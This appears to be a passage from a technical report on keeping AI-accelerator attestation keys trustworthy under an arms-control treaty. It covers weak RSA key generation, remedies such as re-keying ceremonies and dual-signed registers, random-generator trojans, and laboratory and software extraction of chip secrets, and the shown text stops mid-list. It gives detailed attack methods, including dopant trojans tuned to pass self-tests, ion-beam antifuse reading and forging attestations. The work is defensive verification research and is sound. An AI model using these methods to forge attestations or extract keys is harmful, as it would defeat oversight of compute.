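The work is easy to split among many processors, and on average it takes half as long. About three weeks after the announcement, CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) noted reports of more efficient attacks.

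CRoCS confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys, and Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. The affected devices included identity cards, passports and Trusted Platform Modules, the chips that perform attestation in many PCs. The flaw had been in products since at least 2012. Those products had passed certification under two of the main schemes for security hardware, FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria (at the demanding level EAL5+).

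The fault lay in how the library generated RSA primes, not in the random number generators or a secret leaked from a factory. CERT/CC, a US vulnerability coordination centre, notes that elliptic-curve keys from the same library were unaffected, as were RSA keys generated elsewhere. As one workaround, CRoCS suggested generating the RSA key outside the chip and importing it. That avoids the weak primes but brings back the risk that someone keeps a copy of the key.

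None of these sources suggests that Infineon planted the flaw, but it would serve a saboteur well. The researchers found it by studying the statistics of many exported public keys, without taking a chip apart. States should run that kind of test on every module's public key, since it takes almost no effort. It would catch careless sabotage, but not seeds computed from a master key, which have no visible pattern. Publishing the key generation algorithm would help more, because inspectors could then load known seeds and check the public keys, which would be wrong if the library built its primes differently.

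### Four remedies

The remedies either give the chip a new secret once it has left the manufacturer or limit which public keys the verifier accepts.

| Remedy | Copied secret | Recomputable secret | Certified key with no chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy added after delivery | Stops it, if the forger cannot learn the addition | Stops it, on the same condition | Leaves it |
| Re-keying in front of both states | Stops copies made earlier | Stops it, unless the chip ignores its new randomness | Leaves it |
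| Certificates signed by both states | Leaves it | Leaves it | Stops it, if both saw the key come out of a real chip |
| Register of device keys | Leaves it, but exposes duplicates | Leaves it | Stops certificates issued in secret |

#### Entropy added by the owner

CHIPS Alliance designed field entropy for a buyer who suspects that someone obtained the device secret before the chip arrived. The buyer programs the extra fuses, restarts the chip and registers the new local identity key. From then on, the buyer checks the chip against that key and no longer accepts other keys because the factory key certified them. The thief has the device secret *U* but not the field entropy *F*, so cannot compute *C*₂.

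The remedy is vulnerable when the buyer registers the new local key. A thief with *U* also has the factory key and can use it to certify a false local key, so the factory key's signature cannot be the buyer's only evidence. CHIPS Alliance says the procedure must resist a remote attacker who tries to insert a key this way. In practice, the buyer should read the new key directly from a chip that is physically present. The remedy also fails if an attacker reads the fuses later, for instance when a chip goes back to the maker for repair.

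A bigger problem for a treaty is that the owner is the host, which has a reason to cheat. In a company, the owner adding the entropy and the verifier checking the signatures are on the same side. If a treaty host chooses the field entropy, and a friendly maker gives it the device secret and the obfuscation key, it can forge attestations. The verifier therefore has to contribute some of the entropy and hide it from the host. The 256 bits of fuses have room for 128 secret bits from each state, which is too many to guess. But the verifier would have to enter its half into a chip in the host's building, where the cable, the programming tool or the chip itself might record it.

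Adding entropy in the field does not stop a forger from using a key that belongs to no chip. If the verifier still accepts any certificate that chains back to the maker, the forger can present a false factory identity with a false local identity under it.

#### Re-keying in front of both states

Between manufacture and delivery, as many as ten parties may have access to a chip for packaging and testing, according to Flashbots. If the chip generates its key only when it is verified or delivered, those parties have no key to steal. The two states could go further and carry out the last step of provisioning together. With Caliptra's existing commands, the procedure might look like this:

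1. The chips arrive with the seed fuses blank, and inspectors from both states pick a random sample to take apart.
2. The inspectors tell each remaining chip to generate its seed. The chip draws 512 bits from its random number generator and burns them into the fuses.
3. The chip outputs a certificate request containing its new public key, and each state reads it with its own equipment.
4. The inspectors switch the chip permanently to its production state, which disables the seed command.

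Caliptra accepts the seed command only in its manufacturing state, so the states would have to hold the ceremony at the factory or receive unfinished chips. Shipping unfinished chips is awkward for an AI accelerator, because the module is one small block in a large, expensive processor that the maker would normally finish and lock before shipping.

Inspectors should also watch for chips in debug mode. According to the CHIPS Alliance hardware specification, Caliptra replaces the device secret, field entropy and obfuscation key with fixed values in that mode, so that engineers can debug the chip without exposing real secrets. Chips with the same debug values derive the same keys, and the default values are public. Inspectors can therefore compute the public keys that result from the defaults beforehand and reject any chip that presents one.

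Re-keying makes earlier copies of the key useless, but the new key is secret only if the chip uses the fresh random bits. Inspectors can't observe this directly, because they see only the command that goes in and the public key that comes out. A trojan could discard the random bits and compute the seed from the serial number, or a rigged noise circuit could produce predictable bits. If a chip allows repeated re-keying, as OpenTitan does for its owner secret, inspectors could re-key it several times and check that the key changes, but a trojan that includes a counter in its calculation would pass this test. Having both states contribute randomness is a stronger safeguard, provided the chip can show that it used their contributions.

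#### Certificates signed by both states

The direct defense against forged certificates is to require two signatures on each one, one from each state's certificate authority. Neither the maker nor one state alone could then certify a module that doesn't exist. Existing designs come close to supporting this. Caliptra lets an owner's authority endorse the chip's identity keys, and OpenTitan lets an owner replace the maker's chain of certificates with its own. The verifier also has to stop accepting the maker's certificates altogether, because a forger could otherwise use one of those.

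A second signature helps only if the signer knows that the key came from a chip. If both states sign whatever list of public keys the maker sends them, the maker can include a server's key. Both states need to watch each key come out of a chip before signing, so the signing should be part of the re-keying ceremony. Even then, a device hidden in the test socket could pass along a public key from elsewhere, which is a good reason for each state to bring its own socket and work in a shielded room.

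Two signatures do not protect against a secret that has been copied or can be recomputed. The certificate would correctly link the key to a real chip, but the forger would also have the key. Either state could also stop the other from putting new modules into service by refusing to sign.

#### A register of device keys

A register lists the public key of every approved module, and the verifier rejects any key that is not on it. OpenTitan allows this in place of a certificate authority. According to its documentation, a register makes it easier to revoke a single chip, but relying on the maker's register is "no different" from relying on the maker's certificates, because whoever can add entries can add a false one. A register used by two states needs a rule that both must approve each entry and that neither can delete or backdate one. They could each keep a copy and compare running digests,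 as Caliptra does with its logs.

A shared register has some advantages over a set of certificates. Both states can count its entries, so if inspectors have counted 10,000 modules and the register has 10,001 keys, they know that one key has no module. They can also see at once if two chips have the same public key, which would mean somebody loaded the same secret twice. The register also protects the host from false accusations, because a key that somebody creates after the event will not be on it.

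Even if the totals match, a key on a server could have taken the place of a real chip's key. To catch that, an inspector has to visit the module, send it a challenge over a direct connection, and check that the answer matches the registered key. Random visits would be enough, as long as the host cannot predict them. These visits would not reveal a copy of the key, because the real chip would still give the right answer.

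The register doesn't have to be public. A full list of modules reveals roughly how many AI accelerators a state has under the agreement, and the state may prefer to share that only with the other party. But if a state later wants to convince outsiders that an attestation is genuine, it has to show them that module's entry and proof that both states approved the entry before the dispute began.

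## How does a trojan in the random number generator break attestation?

Re-keying a module in front of inspectors from both states does not protect the new key if the maker has weakened the chip's random number generator. The chip chooses its own key, but from so few possible values that the maker can later find it by trying each one.

### How the generator works

A hardware generator needs a source of physical noise, a sampler that turns the noise into bits, and post-processing that removes patterns from the bits. *DH-TRNG* (2025), a proposal for a faster generator, describes these as the standard parts. Intel's Ivy Bridge processors contain a well-documented example, which Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, break down as follows:

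1. The entropy source is a pair of inverters, each feeding the other. The circuit starts balanced between 0 and 1, and thermal noise tips it one way or the other.
2. A health test monitors these bits for signs that the source has become too predictable.
3. A conditioner compresses many noisy bits into a seed made of two 128-bit values, *s* and *t*. It uses AES, the standard cipher, which scrambles a 128-bit block under a key.
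4. A deterministic generator, which Intel calls the rate matcher, stretches each seed into as many random numbers as the processor asks for.

The rate matcher has two 128-bit registers, a key *K* and a counter *c*. To produce an output *r*, it adds 1 to *c* and computes *r* = AES_K(*c*). It then encrypts the next two counter values to get *x* and *y*, and replaces *K* with *K* ⊕ *x* and *c* with *c* ⊕ *y*. When a new seed (*s*, *t*) is ready, it also mixes *s* into *K* and *t* into *c*. At low load it reseeds after every output. At heavy load it may produce several outputs from one seed, up to a limit of 512.

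### Why good-looking output proves so little

A random string has −log₂ *p* bits of min-entropy, where *p* is the probability of its most likely value. A laptop can find a key with 32 bits of min-entropy by brute force, but nobody can do this for a key with 128 bits.

The probability *p* depends on what the guesser knows. Suppose a chip encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with AES under a fixed key. Someone who has the key can compute every block, so for them the output has no min-entropy. To everyone else it looks random, and a statistical test that could tell the difference would break AES. Running such a test on a generator's output after it has gone through AES therefore can't measure how much noise went in, because a pass only shows that AES works.

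This is why the health test comes before the AES stages, at a point where a failing source still leaves visible patterns. The test can't detect anything that goes wrong later.

### The doping trojan

Becker and colleagues first presented their attack in 2013, when nobody had reported a hardware trojan in a real product. Most trojans researchers had designed added gates to the circuit. A dishonest factory would struggle to fit extra gates into a finished layout, and inspectors can see them under a microscope, so Becker and colleagues wanted a trojan that didn't add any.

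An attacker can insert the trojan by changing the doping of a chip's transistors. Factories add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to make regions that are either n-type (with spare electrons) or p-type (short of electrons), and a transistor needs the right arrangement of the two. In an inverter, one transistor connects the output to the supply voltage, which represents 1, and another connects it to ground, which represents 0. Swapping the dopant in the supply-side transistor turns it into a permanent connection to the supply. Swapping the dopant under one contact of the ground-side transistor cuts the connection to ground. The inverter then outputs 1 whatever its input, while the wiring and the outlines of the transistors remain unchanged. Companies already sell a very similar technique for hiding circuits from copycats.

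Becker and colleagues applied this to a design derived from Intel's generator, not to an actual Intel chip. They changed the flip-flops, which each store one bit, so that all 128 bits of *K* and all but *n* bits of *c* are constants known to the attacker. This requires changing four of the 32 transistors in each affected flip-flop, or 896 transistors across 224 flip-flops for *n* = 32. Every output is then the encryption, under a known key, of a counter with only 2³² possible values, yet the output passed every test in NIST's statistical suite.

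The trojan also had to get past the generator's self-test, which runs each time the chip powers up. The test replaces the entropy source with a fixed pseudorandom stream. It then compresses four outputs of the rate matcher, 512 bits in all, into a 32-bit checksum and compares this with a value built into the chip. Intel left out the usual test ports for reading the generator's internal state because an attacker could use them too. The self-test is therefore the only functional test a trojan has to pass.

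Becker and colleagues choose the constants so that the wrong outputs give the right checksum in the self-test. They estimate that this takes about 2³¹ simulated trials on average, since the test input is public and the checksum has only 32 bits. The self-test still catches ordinary manufacturing defects, whereas disabling its error signal would look suspicious because the test would never find any.

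If inspectors could read the generator's output, a simple test for repeats would catch this version of the trojan. Only 2³² outputs are possible, so there is an even chance that two of the first 77,000 or so, which fill just 1.2 megabytes, will be identical. A sound generator would need about 2⁶⁴ outputs to produce a repeat. The NIST suite does not look for repeated 128-bit blocks. The attacker can delay repeats by choosing a larger *n*, but the number of outputs the tester needs is only about the square root of the number of trials the attacker needs. At *n* = 64, the tester must sort about 80 gigabytes of output, while the attacker must search 2⁶⁴ possibilities.

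### From a weak generator to a forged attestation

Suppose a module derives its attestation key from one 128-bit output of this generator, with *n* = 32. The attacker takes the public key from the module's certificate. For each possible counter value, the attacker computes the output, the private key derived from it and the corresponding public key, stopping when that public key matches the one in the certificate.

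Checking all 2³² candidates (about 4.3 billion) takes about 12 hours at an assumed 100,000 per second, and on average the search succeeds in half that time. The attacker can then sign attestations as the device.

One search is enough for a whole production run. The factory's masks determine the doping pattern, so every chip made with them has the same constants, and the attacker can compare each candidate with the public keys of all the modules at once. Outsiders can't run this search because they don't know the 224 fixed bits, although they could attack Infineon's weak RSA keys.

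#### If the generator reseeds during the draw

Most keys need more than one output. A 256-bit private key takes two, and Caliptra's 512-bit seed takes four. If the generator does not reseed between outputs, the first determines the rest, so there are still only 2³² candidates. If it does, each reseed puts new noise into the counter's *n* free bits. Each output can then take any of its 2³² values independently, so two outputs give 2⁶⁴ combinations and four give 2¹²⁸.

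However, the attacker has a shortcut if the module uses the two outputs *a* and *b* directly as an ECDSA private key, *d* = 2¹²⁸*a* + *b*. The public key is *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a public point on the elliptic curve and *dG* means *G* added to itself *d* times. It follows that

*Q* − *a*(2¹²⁸*G*) = *bG*

The attacker computes the right-hand side for all 2³² values of *b* and stores the results in a table, then computes the left-hand side for each value of *a* in turn until the result appears in the table. This takes about 2³³ computations instead of 2⁶⁴. The shortcut depends on the key being a simple sum, so it fails if the module hashes the outputs first, as ML-DSA does with its random seed.

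| How the module makes its key | Search time without reseeding | Search time with reseeding before every output |
|---|---|---|
| One output | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Two outputs, used directly as an ECDSA private key | 12 hours | About a day |
| Two outputs, hashed | 12 hours | 5.8 million years |
| Four outputs, hashed | 12 hours | Out of reach |

These times are for a machine that checks 100,000 candidates per second. A government with a million such machines could finish the 5.8-million-year search in about six years.

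Reseeding therefore matters a lot, and a chip that draws a single key at low load would normally reseed after every output. A saboteur could defeat this by keeping the generator busy with other requests, or by fixing bits elsewhere. For example, if the trojan fixed all but 32 bits of the register that holds the finished seed, reseeding would not help. Designers should still force a reseed before each output and hash the outputs together, since this adds almost no overhead and leaves a saboteur fewer places to attack.

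### A trojan that waits for heat

*An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) divides a trojan into a trigger, which activates it, and a payload, which does the damage. The doping trojan has no trigger and is active from the moment the chip powers up, so a good enough test could detect it at any time. The trojan in *Temperature-Based Hardware Trojan For Ring-Oscillator-Based TRNGs* (Ghandali, Holcomb and Paar, 2019) stays inactive until the chip is hot.

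The trojan targeted an entropy source built from a ring oscillator, a loop of gates around which a signal travels. This design launches three signal edges at once. Thermal noise makes the gaps between them drift until edges collide and only one is left. The number of cycles before this happens is unpredictable, and the generator outputs three bits of the count.

The trojan affects one of the three gates that launch the edges. Two of that gate's transistors get a higher threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor switches on, and the other transistors in the circuit get a lower one. This makes no noticeable difference at normal temperatures, but at 120 °C the gate launches its edge late. The edges then collide within a few cycles, nearly always after the same amount of time, so the output becomes almost periodic. Like the doping trojan, this one adds no gates to the circuit.

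Ghandali and colleagues ran seven NIST tests on the altered generator at three temperatures. It passed all seven at 25 °C and 60 °C. At 120 °C it failed four but still passed three, even though its output was largely predictable. They estimated that an attacker who knew the pattern could find a 128-bit key within 2²⁵ guesses 85% of the time, which takes under six minutes at 100,000 guesses per second. Finding a 256-bit key with 96% probability would take 2⁵⁵ guesses, or about four days on a million machines.

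A host working with the maker could easily exploit this temperature-triggered trojan, because it controls the temperature of the building and can heat a single module. The trigger can be set above the chip's maximum rated temperature, where nobody would normally test it. Inspectors can check the temperature with a thermometer at a key ceremony, but random values that the module draws later, out of their sight, are more exposed. OpenTitan draws a new owner secret at every transfer, and some modules draw a fresh nonce for every ECDSA signature. An attacker who can predict that nonce can compute the private key from the signature.

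Inspectors could test sample modules in an oven, well beyond their rated temperature range. They would have to examine the raw counts, because AES would hide the pattern. Even this may not catch every trojan of this kind. *Attacks on Lightweight Hardware-Based Security Primitives* (Edmonds and Tehranipoor, 2020) reviews another heat-triggered trojan, on a reprogrammable chip, that makes a generator more likely to repeat earlier keys. Neither the NIST suite nor a purpose-built trojan detector found it reliably.

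### A backdoor in the algorithm

A saboteur may not need to alter the chip if the published algorithm already contains the weakness. The best-known suspected example is Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a deterministic generator that NIST standardised in 2006.

In simplified form, Dual EC has a secret state *s* and two public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. Each output is the *x*-coordinate of *sQ* without its top 16 bits, and the next state is the *x*-coordinate of *sP*. The weakness lies in how someone chose the two points. Suppose that person knows a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. Given one output, they try the 2¹⁶ possible values of the missing bits to recover the point *sQ*, and multiply it by *e*:

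*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*

This gives the next state and therefore every later output. To do the same, anyone who doesn't know *e* would have to solve the problem that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on being hard.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. There is no public proof that the US National Security Agency, which promoted the algorithm, knows *e*. NIST dropped Dual EC in 2014, after leaked documents made the suspicion much stronger.

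A chip that used Dual EC could match its published design exactly. Imaging would reveal nothing wrong, and the chip would pass any self-test, because it would be computing what the standard specifies. The states would have to catch this kind of backdoor when they review the design, by rejecting any constant whose origin nobody can explain. The generators that NIST still recommends, which rely on hashing or AES, have no pair of points that could hide such a relationship. The attacker also needs to see at least one output, so the module should never publish a random value straight from the generator that makes its keys.

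### A failure without a saboteur

Generators also fail by accident. In October 2025, AMD disclosed a bug in its Zen 5 processors, which include server chips. The RDSEED instruction, which gives software random bits for use as seeds, could return zero far too often while reporting success. The bug affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction but not the 64-bit form. It first became public on the Linux kernel mailing list. AMD released fixes over the following months and suggested that, in the meantime, software treat a zero as a failure and try again. OSV's *CVE-2025-68313* (2025) records a matching change to Linux that checks for the corrected microcode.

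A key built from 32-bit pieces loses up to 32 bits of min-entropy with each false zero. This fault reached customers even though it was much cruder than the doping trojan and anyone could have found it by counting the zeros. Because such bugs occur, a maker whose generator turns out to be weak can plausibly blame one, so a treaty should probably require the replacement of weak modules without proof of intent.

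### Can inspectors see the doping?

Becker and colleagues called their trojan resistant to optical inspection. The usual method is to strip a chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the design. This reliably shows wires and transistors, but they argued that it does not reliably show the type of dopant. They allowed that a special setup might identify the dopants, but thought it impractical for a design with millions of transistors.

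A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, photographed such changes with an ordinary scanning electron microscope, using passive voltage contrast, a technique that engineers normally use to find faults. The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the chip's surface and leaves it positively charged. A metal contact looks bright if it leads to a large conducting region, because electrons flow in to replace the missing ones, and dark if it leads to a small region, because the charge stays. The dopant determines the size of the region, so swapping the dopant changes the contact's brightness.

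Their test chip contained circuits camouflaged using the same principle as the trojan. After polishing the chip down to the contact layer, just above the silicon, they could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon.

The remaining dispute is about how much work inspection takes. Inspectors have to photograph the contact layer as well as the metal layers, and telling all four combinations apart takes four times the magnification, so up to 16 times as many images. In their slides, Sugawara and colleagues estimate that an AES circuit of 15 kGE (15,000 gate equivalents, each the area of one simple logic gate) needs 77 images per layer at the lower magnification. At 16 times that, the contact layer takes about 1,200 images. A core of 100 kGE would take about 8,000 at the same density, which is a lot of work but well within a state's capabilities.

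However, the test chip had 180 nm features, and modern chips have much smaller ones. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied images of chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, taken from the back. They looked for pairs of cells (the ready-made logic blocks from which designers assemble a chip) that do different things but look the same. They found such pairs at every size, and markedly more at 28 nm. Many were opposites, such as a cell that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. They built a backdoor into Ibex, an open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses, by swapping look-alike cells, and the inspection method could not detect it. They expect that imaging the dopants across a whole die would settle some of these cases but be expensive.

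They also suggest that design tools avoid the look-alike pairs, which software can identify in advance, with little effect on area or speed. This wouldn't stop a factory that alters the doping itself, but two states designing a core together could adopt the rule. The states could also choose an older process with larger features, which would make every kind of imaging easier.

Stripping a chip destroys it, so inspectors can strip only a sample. In *Trojan Awakener*, Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021) tested a method that leaves the chip intact. They stop the chip's clock, vary its supply voltage slightly and scan its back with a laser. The reflected light shows which transistors are on, so inspectors can see a dormant trojan without triggering it. On reprogrammable chips made at 28 and 20 nm, they could detect a change in a single logic gate by comparing the chip with a snapshot of a trusted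 one. For chips with fixed circuits, they only discuss the idea. The method looks promising against the doping trojan, because a register that should hold random bits would show the same bits in every chip. But a laser that can read the generator's registers can also read a secret key, so inspectors should use the method only on modules they will wipe or discard.

### Self-tests that the factory cannot prepare for

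The doping trojan passes the self-test because its designer knows the test inputs in advance. In *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015) propose choosing those inputs only after manufacturing.

In one version, the owner programs a key into the finished chip, and the test circuit derives its inputs from that key. The owner calculates the correct checksum by simulation and programs that in too. A trojan with fixed constants then has about a 1 in 2³² chance of passing. The key doesn't have to stay secret, because the masks already exist by the time anyone learns it, and the owner can change the key at any time.

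In the other version, a remote server sends new starting values for each test, and the chip returns its checksum for the server to check. This suits a treaty better because each state could send its own values, and the module could not pass by simply reporting success. The module would have to reset the generator afterwards so that no test value ends up in a key.

Both versions have two weaknesses. The self-test disconnects the entropy source, so it would miss the heat-triggered trojan or any other fault in the noise circuit. The test circuit also comes from the same factory as the generator. A trojan could compute correctly during tests and use its constants the rest of the time, but it would have to detect the test. That would probably take extra circuitry, which ordinary imaging is good at finding. A keyed self-test may therefore help mainly by forcing the saboteur to make a more visible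 change.

A longer checksum would help too. Matching a 32-bit checksum takes a couple of billion trials, but matching a 256-bit cryptographic digest of the same outputs would be infeasible, even for a saboteur who knew every test input.

### Access to the raw noise

Shortly after the doping trojan became public, Metzger (2013) argued in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, that chip companies should give users access to the raw output of their hardware generators so that users don't have to trust every individual in a long supply chain. Inspectors can search the raw output for bias and repetition that the AES conditioner would hide. They can also vary the temperature and voltage and check whether the noise changes as the physics predicts.

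Inspectors could not detect the doping trojan from raw noise alone, because the trojan does not alter the entropy source. They would also need the chip's finished output. They could then run the recorded noise through a software model of the conditioner and rate matcher, and check that the model's output matches the chip's bit for bit. This test is far stronger than any statistical suite, because everything after the entropy source is deterministic and a single wrong bit would reveal a fault.

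The port that carries the noise is dangerous once the module is in use, as Intel feared, because anyone who records the noise can recompute the key. The states could use the port to test the module at the key ceremony, disable it permanently, and only then have the module draw its real key. However, a trojan might detect that the port is off and then activate. Reading the port on a few randomly chosen modules during service would not solve this, since the port would have to stay usable. A maker could also send the port pseudorandom bits instead of real noise, with a little realistic bias added, so inspectors should image the noise circuit as well as measure it.

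### Mixing several sources

If a module hashes the output of two independent generators together, the attacker has to predict both. Schneier (2013), in *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips*, drew this lesson from the doping trojan. He quoted the Linux developer Theodore Ts'o, who was glad he had resisted pressure from Intel engineers to let Linux's random number device rely only on Intel's instruction.

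The order in which random sources are mixed matters. A reader commenting on Schneier's post claimed that Linux at the time XORed in the processor's random value last, which would let a malicious processor cancel out all the other sources. Hashing the sources together makes this much harder, although a malicious processor that runs the hash could still falsify the result.

The module has to mix in the second noise source after the last register of the first generator. Extra noise that enters earlier, at the conditioner, is useless against the doping trojan, because the stuck registers come later and discard nearly all of it. If both noise circuits come from the same factory, the same saboteur may have tampered with both, so a second circuit protects mainly against accidents like AMD's. Rival states would gain more if each contributed its own random bits, provided neither the maker nor the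 other state learned them.

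## Can the key be kept secret inside the chip?

A key that nobody can guess or recompute must still stay secret for years in a building that the host controls. The host can take a module to a laboratory and try to read the key, or use a backdoor that a manufacturer friendly to the host left in the circuit. Anyone who relies on today's secure processors must assume that nobody holding the chip can extract its root secret "cheaply" or "easily", in Bellemare's words. Recent attacks on commercial chips have made that assumption hard to defend.

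### How a chip holds a bit

Ordinary registers lose their contents without power, so a module needs a few hundred bits of non-volatile storage. In every storage technology, a 1 must differ electrically from a 0 so that the chip can read its own key. As Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, a laboratory that can put a fine enough probe on each cell will therefore always be able to read the key, though the time and cost vary.

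| Storage | How it holds a bit | How a laboratory reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal fuse | A strong current melts a thin wire | Electron microscope, once the layers above are gone (on old chips, an optical microscope) |
| Silicide fuse | A strong current pushes the conductive coating of a silicon strip to one end | Electron microscope |
| Antifuse | A high voltage punches a conducting path through a thin insulator | Ion beam, or very slowly with probes |
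| Flash | Electrons trapped inside a transistor change the voltage at which it switches on | Electron microscope, at least on older chips with large features |
| Battery-backed memory | Two inverters, each feeding the other, hold the bit while they have power | Only while powered, for example with a laser |

Flash is rare on advanced processors because it adds manufacturing steps (eleven extra masks in one 90 nm process). Many designers instead put it on a separate chip, which an attacker can unsolder and read.

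Designers of very high-security devices use battery-backed memory because a tamper sensor can erase it. An attacker has to get past the sensors and keep the power on throughout, but could then probably read the bits with the laser method of Krachenfels and colleagues. In a treaty, the drawback is that a flat battery also destroys the key, so a host could trigger the erasure on purpose and blame an accident.

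Suppliers have long advertised antifuses as practically unreadable. In modern antifuses the insulator is only about a nanometre thick, too thin for an ordinary electron microscope to show the hole. A more powerful transmission electron microscope can show it, but a commercial laboratory quoted Zonenberg and colleagues just over $3,000 per sample. Since a sample covers one bit, or at best a few neighbouring bits, they estimated that reading a 256-bit key would cost more than half a million dollars.

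### Reading antifuses with an ion beam

They then found a much cheaper way. Their target was the RP2350, a low-cost microcontroller made on a 40 nm process, whose maker, Raspberry Pi, had offered a bounty to anyone who could extract a secret from its antifuses. The attack runs as follows:

1. Dissolve the chip's package in nitric acid and polish the chip down to its lowest metal layer.
2. Remove the remaining metal with a focused ion beam, which exposes the contacts above the memory cells.
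3. Scan the contacts with a much weaker ion beam. Its positive charge switches on the transistors in the cells. In a programmed cell the charge drains away through the punctured insulator, and the contact looks bright. In a blank cell the charge has nowhere to go, and the contact looks dark.

This is a form of passive voltage contrast, the technique Sugawara and colleagues used to see doping. Their electron beam would not work here, because its negative charge switches the transistors off.

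Each contact serves two cells, so the image shows a 1 if either holds a 1. This is often enough to recover a key, because the neighbouring cells are likely to be blank. As a stopgap, Zonenberg and colleagues suggest storing the opposite of each bit in the neighbouring cell, so that every pair looks the same, but they expect attackers to find a way to read the two cells separately. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new hacking challenge* lists this weakness as one that a later revision of the chip did not fix.

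The same team estimates in *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025) that preparation takes one to two weeks on test chips, followed by one or two days for each target. The instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university will rent one out for about $200 an hour, or two to three times that with an operator. The team expects similar techniques to work on other antifuse memories. They did not try theirs on features as small as those of a current AI accelerator, though a state would have far more money and time than they had.

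### Encrypting the stored secret

Chip designers often store the secret in encrypted form and build the decryption key into the logic as fixed connections. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend this because a memory array is regular and easy to spot under a microscope, whereas the decryption circuit is hidden among millions of other gates. OpenTitan's fuse controller, in the version that Open Se Cura hosts, scrambles its secret section with a constant built into the circuit. Caliptra does much the same. Its fuses sit outside the Caliptra block, according to the designers' slides for Hot Chips (2023), a chip industry conference, so the secret is also encrypted on its way across the chip.

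As with any shared key, an outsider has to extract the constant from only one chip. The maker can give the constant to the host without extracting it, and each fuse reading then yields a usable secret. The constant also helps a trojan elsewhere on the processor, which could record the encrypted fuse values as they pass.

Joint design makes this protection even weaker. If experts from both states review the complete circuit, both states learn the constant, but if the maker withholds it, part of the circuit goes unexamined. Encryption under a built-in key probably achieves very little between two states with good laboratories. A decryption key derived from each chip's physical variation would avoid the problem, if such keys are reliable enough.

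### A vault that firmware cannot read

Once the module is running, its decrypted keys are in registers, and faulty or hostile firmware might try to copy them. Caliptra puts them in a key vault with 24 slots of 512 bits, which its processor has no wires to read. As CHIPS Alliance describes it, firmware uses a key like this:

1. It names a slot and the engine that should use the key, such as the ECDSA engine.
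2. The hardware checks a label that lists the engines allowed to use that key. Firmware sets the label when it creates the key and cannot change it afterwards.
3. The hardware copies the key into the engine. If the engine is deriving another key, the result goes straight into another slot, and firmware never sees it.
4. The engine erases its copy when it has finished.

The engine that decrypts the fuses also writes directly to the vault, so even the device secret never passes through the processor. Firmware can also lock a slot so that no engine can use its key until the next reset.

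Hostile firmware could still have the hardware sign false statements. Caliptra partly defends against this with a hardware function that hashes all 32 measurement registers together with the challenge and signs the result with the key in slot 7. The hardware reads the registers itself, so firmware can't substitute other values. The hardware also signs each digest only once.

Debugging needs special care because engineers want to see the same things an attacker does. When Caliptra enters debug mode, the hardware erases the secrets and replaces them with the fixed values described earlier. A key derivation already under way might store a new key just afterward, so the hardware signals the firmware, which must trigger another erasure and should only then open the debug port. This last step depends on trustworthy firmware, so a treaty module would do better to handle it entirely in hardware.

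Erasure removes only the working copies, and the fuses keep their contents. A vault therefore protects the key from software and the debug port, but not from an attacker with an ion beam.

### Attestation keys taken from servers

Intel's server processors have two features, SGX and TDX, meant to shield software from the machine's owner. In 2025 several teams broke them by tapping the connection between the processor and its memory. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

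Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device to record memory traffic for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, although earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. When Intel's attestation software signs with ECDSA, it uses the signing nonce a few bits at a time to look up entries in a table. The team learned which ciphertext corresponded to each entry, then looked for those ciphertexts in the memory traffic. This let them recover the nonce, and from it the private key, using a single signature.

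The machines were fully updated, and Intel's attestation service rated them as trusted. With the key, the attackers could sign attestations for software running with no protection. On AMD's latest servers, the same method recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but Chuang and colleagues do not report recovering an AMD attestation key.

Two related attacks worked on an older generation of Intel servers. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes one that recovered an attestation key using another interposer costing under $1,000. KU Leuven announced the other, Battering RAM, which extracted protected data with a module costing less than 50 euros. Intel replied that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD gave the same reply and plans no fix (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory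 Bus Interposition*, 2025). Some users now check that a server is in a data centre they trust, but this doesn't help when the suspected attacker is the data centre's operator.

#### An AMD seed, without opening the case

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root attestation seed from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using software alone. Milan derives a different attestation key for each firmware version. The root seed is *s*(255), and each lower value is the hash of the one above it, *s*(*v* − 1) = H(*s*(*v*)). Firmware of version *v* receives a secret derived from *s*(*v*) and can use it to compute the keys of older versions but not newer ones. Anyone with the root seed can compute the keys of every version.

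Shen and Qin ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a key that all Milan chips share. This shared key authenticates the key that decrypts the firmware, so anyone who obtains it from one chip can substitute a different decryption key on any other. AMD's signature covered only the encrypted firmware, so it stayed valid when the decryption key changed. They tried about 2³² decryption keys, which took a few minutes, until one turned the first four bytes of the firmware into a jump to their own program.

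That program still could not read the seed, because a hardware lock blocks the fuses once the start-up code has read them. But AMD had not blocked writing. A write can turn a 0 into a 1 but never the reverse, which gave them a way to read the seed bit by bit:

1. Set one bit of the seed to 1 and restart the machine.
2. Compare the new attestation key with the previous one.
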